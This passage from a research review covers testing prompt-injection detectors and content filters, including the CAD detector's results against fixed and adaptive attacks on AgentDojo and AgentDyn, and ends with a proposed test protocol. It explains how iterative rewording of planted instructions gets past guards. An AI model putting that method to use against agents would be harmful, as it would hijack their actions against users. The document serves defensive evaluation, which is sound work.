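The updates also contained only unsafe prompts. A guard could have reached 100% detection by learning to treat anything unusual as unsafe, and the test would not have shown this because it had no unusual but harmless prompts. In real use, the novelty check would also flag harmless questions in another language or on an unfamiliar subject, and the system would learn to block them. Someone would need to label the flagged prompts before each update. They would also need to label a random sample, like the one OpenAI used in active learning, because disguised prompts that look ordinary never trigger an update.

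Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on all ten attack types in turn. It detected every test prompt of each type, or 98% on average when they stopped each round of updates early. According to their description, however, they tested the guard on each type just after it had learned that type, so the results don't show whether later updates made it forget earlier attacks. The attacks also didn't change in response to the updated guard.

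### The same defence under fixed and adaptive attack

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive testing. Its detector, CAD, protects AI agents against indirect injections (planted instructions) by removing suspicious sentences from a document before the agent sees it.

A sentence such as "send the payment today" may be harmless in one document and malicious in another, so CAD represents each sentence sⱼ by two lists of numbers joined together:

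φ(sⱼ) and φ(request + document) − φ(request + document without sⱼ)

The network φ turns text into lists of numbers. The first list describes the sentence alone, and the second describes what the sentence adds, given the user's request and the rest of the document. A small classifier then predicts whether the sentence is malicious.

The fixed attack inserts the same standard wording against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the planted instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt as feedback. Liu and colleagues ran both attacks on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They built CAD's training data from examples in AgentDojo. AgentDyn has longer tasks with unfamiliar tools and goals. In the table, "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks, and the other columns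 give the share of attacks that succeed. The last two rows add adversarial training on paraphrased instructions.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: adaptive | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: fixed | AgentDyn: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
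| PromptLocate | 60.5% | 43.8% | 21.0% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 33.6% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| CAD, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| CAD, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

PIGuard and CAD both stop every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeds against PIGuard more than three times as often as against CAD. On AgentDojo's banking tasks alone, PIGuard's failure rate rises from 0% under the fixed attack to 56% under the adaptive one.

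The standard wording worked better than the adaptive attack against PromptLocate and against an agent with no defence. A real attacker could use whichever succeeds, so a fair estimate of risk is at least the higher of the two figures.

Adversarial training made CAD more robust but substantially reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. On AgentDojo, α = 0.05 stopped every adaptive attack, but task completion fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn, the agent could complete almost no tasks at the same setting, which makes the low attack rate worthless. The milder setting, α = 0.01, is a more reasonable compromise. It also works better than making the original detector stricter. On AgentDyn, averaged over the three groups of tasks, 6.5% of adaptive attacks succeeded and the agent completed 26.1% of tasks with α = 0.01, compared with 6.9% and 18.3% when CAD's threshold was halved.

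Training on directly altered features gave nearly the same results as training on paraphrases. With α = 0.01 on AgentDojo, 4.2% of adaptive attacks succeeded and the agent completed 49.4% of tasks. These results suggest that training on altered features, which takes little compute, can protect against real rewording even if the features don't match any real sentence.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. Judging by the percentages, each set has only about 60 ordinary tasks, and the results for plain CAD appear to come from a single training run, while those with adversarial training are averages of three. Six rounds of rewriting is also a modest attack budget. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many attacks succeed more often with more computing power, so a result at one budget supports only limited conclusions.

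### Do gains carry over between rewording and new domains?

CAD's results suggest that making a detector robust to rewording can make it worse on a new domain. With α = 0.05, the share of tasks completed fell by 16 percentage points on AgentDojo, which resembles the training data, and by 33 points on AgentDyn, which doesn't. A likely explanation is that the detector learned to treat a wider range of sentences as malicious, including unfamiliar harmless ones. The drop in completed tasks also varied by type of task. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced successful attacks on banking tasks with almost no drop in completion, but on GitHub tasks it reduced completion a lot and gave little protection.

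For the reverse question, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, tested whether methods meant to help on new data also help against attacks. They trained RoBERTa on the sentence pairs in SNLI to judge whether one follows from the other, and tested it on SNLI, on other collections and on altered text:

| Training data or method | Accuracy on SNLI | Average accuracy on other collections | Robustness to fixed attacks, compared with SNLI only |
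|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.7% | (baseline) |
| A second dataset added | 87.8% | 63.3% | Better |
| Altered copies added | 87.2% | 63.1% | Better |
| Training to ignore known biases | 81.8% | 63.4% | Better |
| The easiest 90% of examples removed | 62.6% | 65.8% | Worse |

Adding data improved both performance on other collections and robustness to rewording, though the gains on other collections were under 2 points. Removing easy examples, which are more likely to contain shortcuts, gave the best average on other collections but made the model easier to fool with rewording. Most of that gain came from tests designed to expose particular shortcuts, and accuracy barely changed or fell on several of the others. The loss of robustness may be partly due to training on a tenth of the data. Even so, a method can improve results on new data while reducing robustness to rewording,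 so testing one doesn't replace testing the other.

A filter on a new forum may face domain shift and adversarial rewording at once. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) tested detectors of machine-written text on paraphrased texts from domains absent from training. Its own method, which adds noise during training, averaged 68.7% accuracy, over 9 points better than the next best but still low for a task with two classes. On some new domains, the method tended to label text as machine-written regardless of who wrote it. Combined tests like this are uncommon. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) noted a gap between research on adversarial robustness and realistic tests on new data.

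### A test protocol

A test of a content filter should measure natural change and deliberate rewording separately, then together. The following steps would avoid most of the problems described above:

1. **Hold out whole datasets.** Run a leave-one-dataset-out test and report the result for each dataset as well as the average. Choose all settings without using labels from the held-out dataset, or state how many were used.

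2. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Choose the threshold on harmless source comments so that the filter flags, say, 1% of them. Keep that threshold for the held-out dataset, and report both the share of abuse caught and the new false-alarm rate. Then reset the threshold to give 1% on the held-out dataset and report the share caught again. The first result shows what would happen on moving the filter unchanged, and the second shows how much of the loss a better threshold could recover. With 1,000 harmless comments, an observed rate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a much smaller sample won't do.

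3. **Check the rewordings.** Reword abusive comments from both the source and the held-out dataset. Give readers the complete texts, mixed with unaltered ones, and have them apply the forum's written policy without seeing the originals. Keep only the rewordings that are still abusive, however odd they sound. Count the share of all these comments that the filter misses, including any whose originals it also missed, and report false alarms on reworded harmless comments separately.

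4. **Leave out a kind of rewording.** If the defence trains on altered text, exclude at least one kind of change from training and test on it. Otherwise a high score may show only that the filter recognises the changes it practised on.

5. **Add an adaptive round.** Let an attacker try to get past the complete system, including its threshold and any detector of altered text. State what the attacker can see and how many attempts are allowed, and report success at several budgets. Apply the same check by readers to every success, and count a comment as missed if either the fixed or the adaptive attack gets it through.

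6. **Update and test again.** Let the owner retrain on the successful attacks, then give the attacker another round against the new filter. After each update, repeat the tests on the original data, on all earlier attacks and on unusual but harmless comments, again at the fixed false-alarm rate.
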